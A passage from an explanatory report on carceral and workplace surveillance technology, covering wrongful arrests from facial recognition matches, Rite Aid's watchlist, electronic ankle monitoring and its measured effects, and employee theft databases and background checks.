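| Angela Lipps | She lived in Tennessee and had never been to North Dakota, where the crime took place | Nearly 6 months |
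| Robert Dillon | He lived 300 miles away, and a witness called the suspect a regular customer | One night |
| Jalil Richardson | His lawyer says records put him at work 400 miles away | Nearly 3 months |

The racial pattern could have several causes. The software may make more false matches among Black people. Police may search for Black suspects more often, or use galleries that contain more Black people. Officers may also fail to check matches, perhaps more often when the suspect is Black. The laboratory results make unequal error plausible, but they cannot show why a particular search went wrong. To separate unequal error from unequal use, researchers would need the number of searches, false matches and arrests for each group.

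The failure to check matches is much easier to document. In the Maryland case, a bank investigator emailed a fraud suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a search that returned Williams. The bank investigator told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. Police in all three counties came to suspect her because of one unverified match, and none of the detectives checked whether she had been in Maryland.

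Line-ups can make a false match look better supported than it is. The software picks out a face that resembles the suspect's, so if officers show it to a witness among photographs of people who look less like the suspect, even an honest witness is likely to choose it. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such a line-up. Police can also search with the wrong image. In one investigation, the security footage was too poor to search, so a detective who thought the suspect resembled the actor Woody Harrelson used a photograph of Harrelson instead.

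Having a second person compare the faces is not a reliable safeguard either. The software tends to fail on difficult pairs, which people also get wrong, and people are generally worse at recognising faces of other races. Evidence unrelated to the face is a better check. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) says that in Dillon's case, a search of licence-plate cameras found no sign of his car near the restaurant around the time of the crime, but police did not tell the court this when they applied for a warrant.

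### Osorio, Richardson and the "lead only" rule

Many police forces already have a rule that a match is only a lead. Under New York's rules, specialists must review matches, and a match does not justify an arrest. New York police nevertheless arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described.

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the system that returned Dillon's photograph, told ABC News (*Man sues law enforcement*, 2026) that results "are never 'matches'" and that responsibility for an arrest based on them lay solely with the officer who made it. NIST's guide supports the first claim, since a high score alone cannot identify anyone. But the sheriff's office is also separating its own responsibility from that of the system's users, like the vendor at the retail conference who said he could not control what his customers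 did.

In November 2026 a federal judge gave the rule more legal force. On 30 August 2024 a man had tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that the detective, Ryan Kilmer, ran a picture from the bank's camera through facial recognition software. The software returned an old booking photograph of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and another man's Facebook profile. Kilmer settled on Osorio. Osorio alleges in his lawsuit that he and the suspect had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair.

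Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. Judge S. Chad Meredith held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). At this stage, he also refused to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they break clearly established law.

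The ruling lets the case go ahead but does not decide it. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and different facts may emerge later in the case. An officer who had added a weak line-up to the match could more easily avoid the judge's reasoning, because the match would no longer be the only evidence.

Richardson's case shows how much harm an arrest can do before anyone tests the evidence. Oladeji (2026), in *North Carolina man says AI misidentification led to wrongful arrest*, reports that Jacksonville investigators were looking for someone who had sold a stolen car using a fake Georgia identity card. Facial recognition reportedly identified Richardson with "85% accuracy". Police arrested him at home in Charlotte, and he was jailed for about a month there and more than 50 days in Florida. He says he lost his job, his home and custody of two children. The sheriff's office says the match was only one factor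 in the arrest. Richardson told Action News Jax that investigators never properly checked whether he had been in Florida (*Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*, 2026).

### Rite Aid's watchlist

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, provides the clearest evidence of unequal use. From 2012 to 2020 it used facial recognition to look for people it suspected of shoplifting. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, found that the system produced thousands of false matches. Employees in hundreds of stores followed customers, searched them or called the police because of an alert. In one case they searched an 11-year-old girl.

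The chain installed the system mainly in areas where many residents were not white. This alone could produce a racial disparity in false alerts. Suppose a chain has 100 shops in mostly Black areas and 100 in mostly white areas, and each shop has 1,000 visitors a day. The chain installs the system in 80 shops in the first group and 20 in the second. If the software wrongly flags one visitor in 10,000 in both groups, it will produce eight false alerts a day in the mostly Black areas and two in the mostly white ones.

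The FTC found that Rite Aid's facial recognition system had higher false positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. It also found that the company had not tested the system's accuracy, enforced standards for watchlist photographs, tracked false alerts or properly trained the staff who had to act on them. In 2023 the agency banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years.

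A defender could argue that a chain should put cameras where it loses the most stock, but that would explain only where Rite Aid's cameras were, not why the company failed to count its mistakes. Its use of the system closely fits the definition of carceral logic, since it treated customers as suspects, watched for their return and threw some of them out. Other retailers still use facial recognition, including the supermarket chain Wegmans, which uses it to spot accused shoplifters.

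### When an employer's app rejects a worker

A shop's customer suffers when the software matches her to someone else, while a worker who has to scan her face to log in may lose pay if it fails to recognize her.

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in England, lost access to his account after the app's checks failed to match his selfies, and he brought a race discrimination claim. Uber denied that automated face checks were why he lost access. They settled in 2024, so no tribunal decided whether the software worked less well on Black faces.

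NIST finds much smaller demographic gaps in missed matches than in false matches. Missed matches depend heavily on the photograph, though, and poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed. A courier taking a selfie on a dark street has little control over the lighting. Frequent checks also raise a worker's chance of being wrongly rejected at some point. If the software wrongly rejects one selfie in 500, a courier who takes one on each of 250 shifts has a 39 per cent chance of at least one rejection in a year. A second attempt may solve the problem, but not if the cause is an old profile photograph or a badly lit street. An employer could greatly reduce the harm by letting workers log in another way while someone checks the photographs.

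### Face scans by immigration officers

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports people, uses facial recognition, including an app on officers' phones, to identify people and determine their immigration status. Because a face doesn't show citizenship, the software can only link it to a record, which may be out of date or belong to someone else. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a false match could lead ICE to detain or deport an American citizen.

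The gallery of photographs used in a face search can reflect legal status, as border records do. Non-citizens entering the United States must have their faces scanned, and the government keeps their photographs for 75 years. Citizens can opt out, and the government deletes their photographs after 12 hours. If officers searched only those records for a citizen whose photograph was not among them, any match would be false. Detectives investigating a bank fraud have time to check where a suspect was, but an officer deciding whether to detain someone in the street may rely only on the result on a phone.

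### What greater accuracy would change

Police have good reasons to want the software. In New York, facial recognition led to 2,878 arrests by police in its first five years of use. Police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children, and in 2023 the FBI worked with an American child-protection centre to identify or arrest 68 suspected traffickers. Without a match, a detective may have no lead, or may rely on a witness's memory or a colleague's hunch. In some research, current software recognises faces more accurately than the typical person.

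Arrest counts do not show how many of the people arrested were guilty, or how many cases police would have solved anyway. But finding a kidnapped child is a real benefit, and critics who want a complete ban have to accept that it may leave some victims without help.

Defenders also point out that the software keeps improving. The error rate for matching mugshots in 2025 was a fifth of what it had been in 2020. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes that even where the error rate for one group is over 100 times that of another, the absolute difference is often less than one percentage point. If false matches become rare enough for everyone, a large ratio between groups will matter much less.

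Several things limit that argument so far. The leading mugshot product missed about 18 times as many correct matches when the photo being searched came from a kiosk camera, and security footage is often worse. Grother, who runs NIST's tests, has raised the risk that agencies may keep using old software. Police may also run more searches as results improve. If developers cut the false match rate to a tenth and police run twenty times as many searches, the number of false matches doubles.

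Better software might even make some mistakes harder to catch. When the culprit is not in the gallery, a better algorithm may find closer lookalikes, which witnesses and officers would be more likely to accept. Requiring evidence unrelated to the suspect's face would prevent more of these arrests than improving the matching further.

Abolitionists argue that perfect accuracy would make matters worse, because the police could then follow anyone from camera to camera. The Chinese government has used facial recognition widely to monitor Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and fewer errors would make that surveillance more effective. A perfect system could also carry over earlier discrimination, like the hypothetical clerk's flawless list under the Black Codes. For example, police might fine one neighbourhood more heavily than others for the same conduct, then use the system to find everyone with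 an unpaid fine.

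## Ankle tags and tracking apps outside prison

A court, parole body or immigration authority orders someone to wear an ankle device or use a phone app, and can lock them up if they break the rules that come with it. People monitored this way know they are under surveillance, whereas someone who walks past a police camera may never learn that software searched for their face.

Much of the disagreement about tagging is over whether tags more often get people out of cells or restrict people who would otherwise have gone home without a tag.

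### From the order to the sanction

A tagging order sets rules about place and time. A curfew requires someone to stay home for certain hours, often overnight, while house arrest requires them to stay there all day except for approved trips. An exclusion zone bars them from an area, such as the streets around a victim's home.

The equipment used depends on the rules the person must follow. A radio-frequency tag signals to a unit in the wearer's home, which registers when he leaves but not where he goes. A GPS tag calculates its position from satellite signals and sends it over the mobile network, so an officer can follow the wearer's route. A phone app can also track location, and may require the user to check in with a selfie or a few spoken words, which software compares with a stored record of his face or voice.

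The system sends an alert if the wearer goes out at the wrong time, enters a forbidden area, tampers with the tag or lets the battery run out. In many places the alert goes first to the private company that supplies the equipment, which notifies the agency. An officer then decides whether to ring the wearer, give a warning or report a breach. A reported breach can lead to tighter rules or jail.

*Release, Detain, or Surveil?* (Rivera, 2022) describes very strict rules for defendants awaiting trial in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Defendants could leave home only at times the sheriff's office had approved, generally two days ahead. They had to agree to warrantless searches of their homes, and could be charged with felony theft if the equipment went missing or was damaged.

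GPS tags need charging once or twice a day. If one dies during a late shift, it can look like an escape, because the record has the same gap as if the wearer had disabled the tag. Thick walls and weak mobile coverage also cause gaps, and an inaccurate location reading can place someone across the street when he is at home. *People on Electronic Monitoring* (Zhang, Kang-Brown and Kotler, 2024) reports that faulty batteries and poor connections cause false alarms, and that people can go to jail for forgetting to charge a tag. Cook County has since moved to GPS tags, which have also produced false alarms, according to Rivera's *Supplemental Appendix* (2025).

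If each tag has a 1 per cent chance of a false alert on any day, someone who wears one for 100 days has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alert, and a county with 1,000 tags will get about ten a day. An officer who rings the wearer first can clear up most of them, but one who reports every alert as a breach will regularly accuse people who were at home. Nobody knows how often this ends in jail. According to Truthout, a left-wing news site, most state and local authorities keep no serious records of how often they return people to custody for breaking tagging rules.

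### How many people are on tags

The United States has no national survey of tagging, so Zhang and colleagues at the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and campaigning organisation, gathered figures from federal agencies, all 50 states and more than 500 counties. They estimated that 254,700 adults were under electronic monitoring in 2021, including people on phone apps and alcohol monitors. The criminal courts and prison system accounted for 150,700 of them and ICE, the immigration agency, for 103,900. ICE's figure more than tripled to 360,000 in 2022, which probably took the total to nearly half a million. Given how fast ICE's figure rose, it may be very different now.

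No national breakdown by race exists. In Chicago in 2021, Black people were 23 per cent of residents and 74 per cent of people on tags. In Los Angeles County the same year, 31 per cent of people on tags before trial were Black, 53 per cent Latino and 12 per cent white, according to UCLA School of Law.

These shares are hard to interpret without knowing what the tags replaced. The 74 per cent in Chicago would mean that Black defendants got most of the benefit if everyone on a tag would otherwise have been in jail, but most of the burden if everyone would otherwise have been free. A fair test would compare defendants with similar charges and records, and count how many of each race were released without a tag, released with one or kept in jail. In Rivera's data, Black defendants were more likely to be tagged or jailed, but this raw comparison does not adjust for charges or past cases.

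Many programmes also charge the people they track. Vera Institute of Justice's *Electronic Monitoring Is an Extension of Mass Incarceration* says that some people have paid companies hundreds of dollars a week, in some cases half their income or as much as their rent. Late payment can count as a violation, so people can be jailed because they cannot afford the fees. However, Rivera found little sign of such fees for defendants awaiting trial in Cook County.

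### E-carceration

Michelle Alexander, who wrote *The New Jim Crow*, and the activist James Kilgore are among the best-known critics of tagging. They argue that it moves confinement into the home instead of ending it. Critics call this "e-carceration", short for electronic incarceration. Alexander warns that whole communities could end up in digital prisons, shut out of the neighbourhoods where jobs are.

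Cook County's rules give this argument some support, because the county counts days on the sheriff's tags as days served in jail. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, a 2022 Harvard Kennedy School paper by Sandra Susan Smith and Cierra Robson, found that defendants on tags in San Francisco constantly had to choose between bad options, such as breaking the programme's rules or losing a job. People on tags have also told researchers that they struggled to get permission to buy groceries, attend religious services or take their children to school.

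Reform has loosened the rules in Illinois, which now guarantees people on tags two movement days so that they can get essentials without asking for permission. But Chicago Appleseed's *The Impact of the Pretrial Fairness Act on Electronic Monitoring* found that any more time out was still difficult to get.

In a 2021 survey of nearly 150 people whom ICE had put on ankle monitors, 90 per cent reported pain or discomfort, one in five reported electric shocks, and 88 per cent reported effects such as anxiety, poor sleep or isolation. The survey had no comparison group, and people facing deportation have many other reasons to be anxious, but the monitors are the only likely explanation for the shocks.

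Tagging fits the definition of carceral logic better than anything an employer does. Home care aides compared their check-in app to an ankle monitor, but an aide can leave her phone behind when her shift ends. Still, calling tagging "an alternative form of prison" exaggerates what many people on tags experience. Someone with an overnight curfew can work, see friends and sleep beside his partner, and most prisoners would swap places with him. But he has reason to be grateful for the tag only if he would otherwise be in prison.

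### Tags in place of prison

Judges usually give tags to people who are already less likely to reoffend, so simply comparing them with released prisoners makes tags look more effective than they are. Two studies avoid this problem by using the chance assignment of people to judges, as Kleinberg's bail study did.

In Argentina, courts assigned detainees to judges at random, and some judges were much more willing than others, for ideological reasons, to use tags. *Criminal Recidivism after Prison and Electronic Monitoring* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2013) compared rearrest rates for people who had left prison and people who had finished with the tag. An earlier version (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2009) put the raw rates at 22 per cent after prison and 13 per cent after tagging. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Electronic Monitoring Program in the Province of Buenos Aires* reports that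 tagging, compared with prison, reduced the rearrest rate by an estimated 11 to 16 percentage points, or roughly half.

That is a very large effect, but part of it may reflect the harm that Argentine prisons did, since they were in bad condition. Tags might have less of an advantage over better prisons.

The Australian evidence is similar. Williams and Weatherburn (2022), in *Can Electronic Monitoring Reduce Reoffending?*, also used the near-random assignment of judges, this time to study people convicted of non-violent offences. Those who got a tag instead of prison were 22 percentage points less likely to have reoffended after five years and 11 points less likely after ten. They committed 45 per cent fewer offences over the ten years. Williams and Weatherburn counted offences from the date of sentencing, so the tagged group reoffended less even though its members were at home while the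 others were locked up.

An earlier version, Williams (2019), estimated that the justice system saved about $30,000 for each person who served a sentence on a tag instead of in prison. It also estimated that tagging reduced reoffending within two years by 43 percentage points among people under 30. That effect is so large that the finding needs to be replicated elsewhere before anyone relies on it.

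A 2020 meta-analysis of results from several countries found a smaller effect in the same direction. Sinclair and McAlonan (2025), in *Impact Evaluation of the Acquisitive Crime Electronic Monitoring Project*, report its finding that tagging reduced reoffending when courts used it instead of prison after a conviction. The odds of reoffending were 1.41 times as high without the tag (margin of error 1.08 to 1.85). If 40 per cent of released prisoners reoffended, about 32 per cent of people on tags would. The meta-analysis found no clear effect for tags used before sentencing or after release from prison.

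### Cook County compares tags with jail and with release

Most economists who studied tagging compared it with custody, in countries other than the United States. Rivera's study is unusually useful because it compares tagging with both release and jail in the same court. Seven judges ran Chicago's central bond court between July 2013 and December 2015, one on any given day, so a defendant's judge depended on the date. The judges differed in how readily they released people, tagged them or kept them in jail. The table gives the estimated effects for felony defendants.

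| Outcome | Tag compared with release | Tag compared with jail |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a court date | 5.5 points lower | 7 points higher |
| New case before the first one ended | 7.1 points higher | 16 points higher |
| Sentence of incarceration | No clear difference | 4.9 points lower |

Missed court dates fall with the tag in one column and rise in the other, although the device and its rules are the same. A defendant in jail has few chances to miss a hearing or commit a burglary, so any form of release looks worse than jail on those measures. The Argentine study avoids this problem because it follows people after their time in prison or on the tag has ended.

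Defendants on tags committed more crime than those in jail, but the extra crime was mostly minor. Rivera estimated its cost at about $2,600 per defendant, in a calculation that limits the influence of a few murder charges. Jailing the average defendant cost the county an extra $3,000 to $9,000. Defendants on tags were also less likely to be sentenced to incarceration, perhaps because people in jail are under more pressure to plead guilty. Rivera concludes that tagging is probably an adequate substitute for jail.

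The comparison with release is much less favourable. For every 1,000 defendants who would otherwise have been released without a tag, tagging would lead to about 40 more being charged with breaking bond conditions or escaping. More than half of the new cases with such a charge involved no other offence, so many people faced new charges only because of the rules attached to the tag.

Some of the other new cases may reflect better detection, since officers who can search a home without a warrant will find more drugs. Rivera's estimates for minor crime also depend on the method. Minor crime rises in the model behind the table, but falls slightly for most defendants in a second model that lets the effect vary from person to person. Even under generous assumptions, the tag prevented less than $10,000 worth of crime for the average defendant, and the true figure could be close to zero. The fall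 in missed hearings is a benefit, but text message reminders can also get people to court, and they restrict their freedom far less.

These numbers come from the 2022 working paper. Rivera later extended the data to May 2017, so the final estimates may differ.

### Tags on top of ordinary supervision

Abolitionists might conclude that adding a tag to someone who would be free anyway never does any good. Two British government studies suggest otherwise.

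From April 2021, the Ministry of Justice made GPS tags compulsory in some areas for people leaving prison after sentences of a year or more for theft, burglary or robbery. These people would have been released under supervision anyway. Sinclair and McAlonan matched the tagged men with similar untagged men. Within a year, 26.2 per cent of the tagged men had reoffended, compared with 33.2 per cent of the untagged men. The tags made no detectable difference to how many people returned to prison for breaking their conditions, a number critics would have expected to rise.

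The tags also cleared people of suspicion. When someone reported a burglary, police could check whether any tagged people had been nearby. Ruling out suspects early in this way may have led to some 16,000 fewer arrests. An accurate record of an evening at home could help a man whom police would question after every local break-in.

The second study covered curfew tags that courts added to community sentences. *Assessing the effectiveness of Radio Frequency Electronic Monitoring* (Brunton-Smith, 2025) found that 17 per cent of people on community orders were reconvicted for offences committed during the typical tagging period, against 22 per cent of similar people without tags. For suspended sentences, the figures were 15 and 18 per cent. In the year after a community order ended, the two groups had about the same reconviction rates, so the tag seems to have worked mainly by keeping people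 indoors. In a later summary, Brunton-Smith (2026) adds that 7 per cent of people with tags broke the conditions of their sentence, compared with 16 per cent of those without.

This is the opposite of what happened in Chicago. The rules may explain the difference, because a nightly curfew is much easier to keep than house arrest with two days' notice for a trip to the shops. The method may also explain some of it, because matching can only account for what is in the records. A court can decline to tag someone if the person he lives with refuses to cooperate, so people with a settled home may have been more likely to get a tag, and they may also have been more likely to stay out of trouble.

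### Who would have been in jail?

Suppose a county puts 1,000 people on ankle tags for 100 days each. If 800 of them would otherwise have been in jail, the programme prevents 80,000 days in jail and adds 20,000 days of restrictions on people who would have been free. If only 200 would have been in jail, it prevents 20,000 days in jail and adds 80,000 days of restrictions. The county could publish the same number of tags in both cases and call them all alternatives to incarceration.

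The aim of saving money is a poor safeguard against needless tagging. A tag in Cook County cost about $15 a day in 2021, while a place in jail typically costs between $100 and $200. If jail costs $150 a day, the county breaks even on tagging 1,000 people when just 100 of them would otherwise have been in jail. It could therefore put the other 900 under needless house arrest without losing money. The real break-even number is higher, because a jail with a few empty beds still pays its guards.

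In June 2013, during a jail overcrowding crisis, judges in Chicago got a new kind of tagging order, which they used for some people they would have jailed and for others they would have released. According to a 2022 review for Cook County, the county's use of tags "far exceeds other justice systems". In San Francisco, tagging grew after a 2018 court ruling that made judges consider whether defendants could afford bail. The county had rarely tagged more than 100 people a year before trial, but by 2020 it was tagging over 1,000. Some of them might otherwise have been jailed because they were poor, and others might have been released without a tag.

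National trends do not show whether tagging replaces incarceration. Tagging grew nearly fivefold between 2005 and 2021 while the number of people in jails and prisons fell by 16 per cent, but Criminal Legal News notes that the two trends are poorly correlated. Zhang and colleagues also found that many places with heavy tagging did not use it to reduce their jail populations.

*Can we reduce the imprisonment rate without endangering public safety?* (Williams and Weatherburn, 2025) proposes tagging as a way to cut American imprisonment, which costs more than $80 billion a year. The paper's Australian results support this proposal if judges tag people they would otherwise have sent to prison, but provide little evidence about tagging people who would otherwise have got probation. A legislature could help limit tags to the first group by letting judges consider a tag only after they have decided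 on custody and given their reasons. Some judges might then threaten jail just to justify a tag, but an appeal court could examine their reasons.

England and Wales have the opposite problem from Chicago. Gormley and Hamilton (2025) report in *Electronic Monitoring* that only 3 per cent of people serving court orders in the community were on tags in mid-2025. Most people on tags in England and Wales were on bail or had left prison.

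### Immigration and the phone app

Most of the people ICE monitored electronically in November 2022 would probably have been free without the monitoring. The agency was then holding about 30,000 people and monitoring more than 340,000. Even at its 2019 level of about 55,000 detainees, it could have held only a small fraction of the monitored group at one time. Because detention is often brief, more of them might have been detained at some point than these figures suggest. Without monitoring, some might also have been harder to find when their hearings were due, which is the government's reason for tracking them.

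EFF, a digital rights group, says that ICE has bought all its monitoring equipment from BI Incorporated since 2004, and that the company has recently shifted from ankle monitors to phone apps. Petra Molnar co-wrote both the report on carceral AI and another report that describes apps, biometric check-ins and ankle tags as "digital detention". When Marketplace asked her the title question of *Is surveillance technology a more humane alternative to detaining immigrants?* (2025), she said that it depends.

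A tracking app is more comfortable than an ankle tag, and people at work can't tell that a colleague has one. The American Probation and Parole Association also likes the calendar function, which helps people remember appointments. But a phone can break, run out of credit or fail to recognise its owner. When the software wrongly rejects a selfie, a courier may lose a day's pay, but an immigrant has to persuade an officer who can detain him that it was a mistake. An agency that uses apps can also afford to monitor many more people, because it no longer has to buy and fit a device for each one.

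### What people who have been through parole want

Hardly anyone asks people under supervision what technology they would choose. *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole* describes an exception, a postal survey of 31 mostly Hispanic men who had faced parole boards in California. The questions were about preparing for a hearing, so the answers cannot show whether the men would accept a tag as a condition of release.

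They said that a man who spoke roughly confirmed the board's picture of a criminal, but one who had educated himself in prison could come across as "manipulative". Several wanted software that would collect their certificates and sort their progress into the categories the board uses. One suggested that a commissioner who overruled an AI assessment should have to "clearly articulate why". Others wanted practice hearings, a list of employers willing to hire people with convictions, and explanations in Spanish for relatives who were doing much of the paperwork.

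These men wanted records of what they had done right, but a tag produces an alert only when something goes wrong. A parole officer who sees three missed check-ins may never learn about the ninety shifts the man worked in between. The researchers see a danger in the men's proposals too. If an app taught men to use the board's language, the board might come to expect it, and a man without the app, or without a family to use it for him, could be worse off than before.

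## How records pass between employers, data sellers and the state

A cashier who loses her job over a suspected theft can usually apply to another shop that will form its own view of her, unless the first shop has already sent it the accusation. Employers also buy records that originally came from the police, and some of the data they collect themselves goes to companies their workers have never heard of.

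### How a theft accusation reaches the next employer

The best-documented theft database is Esteem, which LexisNexis ran until it sold the business to First Advantage in February 2013. *Goode v. LexisNexis Risk & Information Analytics Group, Inc* (DuBois, 2012), a federal court ruling from Pennsylvania, describes how it worked. Judge DuBois was deciding only whether the workers' lawsuit could go ahead, so he took their account as true.

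Retailers paid to join and had to report theft by their own staff and customers. They could report someone only if they had referred the case for prosecution or the person had admitted guilt. For an admission, the retailer included a signed statement. When a reported worker later applied to another member retailer, LexisNexis looked for a matching entry, compared the personal details and scored the applicant under rules it had agreed with that retailer. It labelled anyone who scored below the threshold "noncompetitive".

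LexisNexis then sent the shop a report, without the signed statement. It also wrote to the applicant on the shop's letterhead, enclosing the report and a disclaimer that LexisNexis "did not participate in any employment decision". A final letter followed several days later.

The value of a signed admission as evidence depends on how the shop obtained it. *Retailers Track Employee Thefts in Vast Databases* (Clifford and Silver-Greenberg, 2013) describes the case of Keesha Goode, a clerk at the discount store Forman Mills. In 2008 the store accused her of not ringing up a former employee's purchases, worth $34.97, and questioned her for nearly two hours. Goode, who maintains her innocence, said she wrote a statement because she was afraid of going to jail. In it she wrote, "I was just doing my job." The Esteem database listed this as a "verified admission" of theft.

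Goode found out when she applied to Family Dollar the following year. She disputed the entry, and LexisNexis replied that it had reinvestigated and found the report accurate. Comparing an entry with the retailer's paperwork can show that the entry belongs to the right person, but not that the person stole anything.

Victoria Goodman had been a cashier at Rite Aid for three years when she applied for a promotion. Rite Aid searched Esteem and fired her, then took her back after she filed a union grievance. Her statement, about a fan from a Dollar General store, had one passage describing the incident and another, apparently in a different person's handwriting, that said, "I really thought I bought the fan." A third worker, Kyra Moore, had written that she left some socks at a CVS checkout and never came back to buy them. Rite Aid's search labelled her noncompetitive too. The workers alleged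 that LexisNexis had no rules on what counted as an admission or how a shop could get one, according to Courthouse News.

### What the lawsuits changed

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 US law, covers reports that companies sell for decisions about jobs, credit and housing. Anyone who plans to use such a report to make a decision against a worker must first send her a copy and explain her rights. DuBois held that the "noncompetitive" label was itself such a decision because, according to the workers, the shops did not review it. By the time the letter arrived, the applicant had no real chance to change the result.

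He also held that workers who asked for their files should have received the signed statements, since a statement was the only evidence of the theft. He thought the dispute over the label was close and found no sign that LexisNexis had deliberately or recklessly broken the law on that point. But he let the workers pursue a claim that it had wilfully withheld the statements.

The FTC (2013) closed its inquiry by letter without taking action, but its staff worried that people who signed admissions did not know other employers might see them. First Advantage agreed to make retailers warn workers clearly at the time of signing. A warning would have told Goode what she was risking, though someone who fears arrest may sign anyway.

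In 2014 LexisNexis agreed to suspend Esteem as part of a settlement. Bucher (2014) reports that about 3,000 people who had asked for their files or disputed an entry would get roughly $800 each, or $2.4 million in all. Other people with negative reports would get no money but could still sue individually. The settlement did not decide who was telling the truth, and neither Goode nor Goodman had been charged with theft.

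Another job applicant, Tsang, sued in California, where employers may not consider an arrest or detention that did not lead to a conviction. He argued that a database should not be able to supply information that an employer may not seek for itself, according to Orrick's *I Did It...But Don't Tell* (2014). He also said in his complaint that an entry in the database disqualified people for seven years, a heavier penalty than a conviction for the alleged theft would have brought, according to Top Class Actions' *Class Action Says Esteem Database Denies Jobseekers Due Process*.

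HireRight also ran a theft database similar to Esteem, and Van Oort came across a theft database at a retail conference during research that ended in 2018. The *List of Consumer Reporting Companies* (2025) from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, includes First Advantage and HireRight among its employment screeners but does not mention theft databases. The list relies on companies' descriptions of themselves and does not cover the whole industry, so the omission is only weak evidence that the databases no longer exist.

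### Arrest records and mistaken identity

Employment screeners sell records of arrests and convictions, and some keep checking on workers after an employer hires them. If police arrest someone because of a false face match, the arrest can still turn up in a background check after prosecutors drop the case. An employer who rejects everyone with an arrest record carries any racial bias in policing into hiring.

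Covington's *Fair Credit Reporting Act Update 2024* (2025) summarises an opinion in which the regulator told screeners that a report of a court case must include the outcome, if one exists. The regulator withdrew a batch of its guidance in May 2025 (Hudson Cook, 2026), so the opinion may no longer apply. The Act itself bars most reports of arrests after seven years, and the withdrawal did not change that limit.

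A report can also describe the wrong person. LexisNexis ran a check on a job applicant named David Smith and returned the criminal record of a David Oscar Smith. The middle initial on the applicant's credit report did not match, and testimony showed that LexisNexis did not investigate. The employer withdrew its offer. EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, says the employer hired him six weeks later, after he had proved who he was.

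Some official records make such mistakes hard to avoid. According to Troutman Pepper (2020), Pennsylvania's sex-offender registry gives only a name and a year of birth. Suppose 3,000 men share a name and their birth years are spread evenly over 60 years, so that about 50 were born in each year. If one of those 50 is on the registry, a search by name and year will also return his entry for the other 49. If the registry gave full dates of birth, the chance that any of the 49 matched him would be about 13 per cent.

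Courts have disagreed about how much checking background screeners must do. LexPlug's *Henderson v. Corelogic National Background Data, LLC* covers a company that sold criminal records in bulk to other screeners. It says the court held that a record may not be "complete" if it lacks the details needed to link it to the right person, and that the Fair Credit Reporting Act still applied to the company even though it sold through an intermediary. Foley & Lardner's *Eighth Circuit Affirms That Consumer Reporting Agencies May Reasonably Rely* describes a more lenient decision, which lets screeners reasonably rely on official court records. That is fair to screeners who copy a court's mistake, but it does not help applicants whose records are wrong.

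These lawsuits show how errors happen, but they don't measure how common errors are. To estimate that, researchers would need to check a random sample of reports against court files and fingerprints. They would also need to compare error rates by race, since false matches could be more common in groups where many people share a few surnames.

### Products with customers on both sides

Theft databases and background checks move a record from one setting to another. A company can also sell the same software to employers and to the justice system. McErlean and colleagues give three examples, which they call preliminary. One is Rite Aid, which they say used facial recognition to monitor workers as well as to deter crime.

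Another is Veriato, which sells software for monitoring productivity. They report that it was also used to monitor people on parole, citing a 2023 case study on Veriato's website. A company has little reason to invent a customer in the justice system, so the case study is reasonable evidence that the software was used this way. Its title suggests that the software kept people from reoffending, but the case study is much weaker evidence of that.

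McErlean and colleagues say that CLEAR, a search tool from Thomson Reuters, is typically licensed only to law enforcement, but that Amazon has implied it has access. The claim about Amazon comes from a 2021 report by Wilneida Negrón for Coworker, a group that helps workers organise. Even if Amazon does have access, it may not use the tool to look up workers.

An office and a parole agency could both use the same product, such as Veriato, without either seeing the other's records.

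### Where monitoring software sends workers' data

There is better evidence that monitoring companies pass data to other businesses. According to Northeastern University, researchers there and at other institutions signed up as an employer with nine monitoring services, including Hubstaff, Time Doctor 2 and Buddy Punch, and recorded where the data went. *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026) reports that all nine sent identifying details, such as names and email addresses, to outside companies. The researchers counted 121 instances, with recipients including Google, Facebook and Microsoft.

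All nine services also sent information about online activity, such as the pages someone visited or the device they used. Each service contacted between 14 and 54 outside web domains, and together they contacted 145. Only two of the nine companies named any recipients in their public documents, and both lists were incomplete. Three of the services could collect a worker's precise location while the app ran in the background.

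*As workplace surveillance grows* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the programs had shared personal data with "hundreds" of data brokers and technology companies. This overstates the finding, because one company can own several domains, as Google does, and some recipients process payments or answer customers' questions, which a service may need to run. Managers' accounts made up 76 of the 121 instances, so bosses were exposed too. The study did not find that any of the data reached the police.

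An email address can link a work record to everything else a data seller holds about a person. Negrón and Aiha Nguyen warn in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that a company can also treat workers' data as an asset to sell in a merger or bankruptcy. A worker who agrees to use an employer's app may have no say over who later owns the records it collects.

In *NCLC Comments to CFPB RFI on Data Brokers*, a submission on behalf of consumers, Wu (2023) objects that the three big credit bureaus claim the Fair Credit Reporting Act does not cover some of their products. Experian claims this even for information from its main credit database. If such a claim is right, people have no right under the Act to see or correct what that product contains.

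### Benefits, taxes and immigration

Government agencies also use records from other settings. *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (Brayne, 2014) describes Operation Talon, in which officials used food stamp offices to catch people with outstanding warrants. Callers told them there was a problem with their benefits, or that they were due a bonus, and asked them to come to the office, where a sheriff's officer was waiting. The operation led to more than 10,000 arrests between 1997 and 2006.

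The police had a lawful reason to look for these people. But anyone who heard about the operation, including people who needed food and had no warrant against them, had a new reason to be wary of calls from the benefits office.

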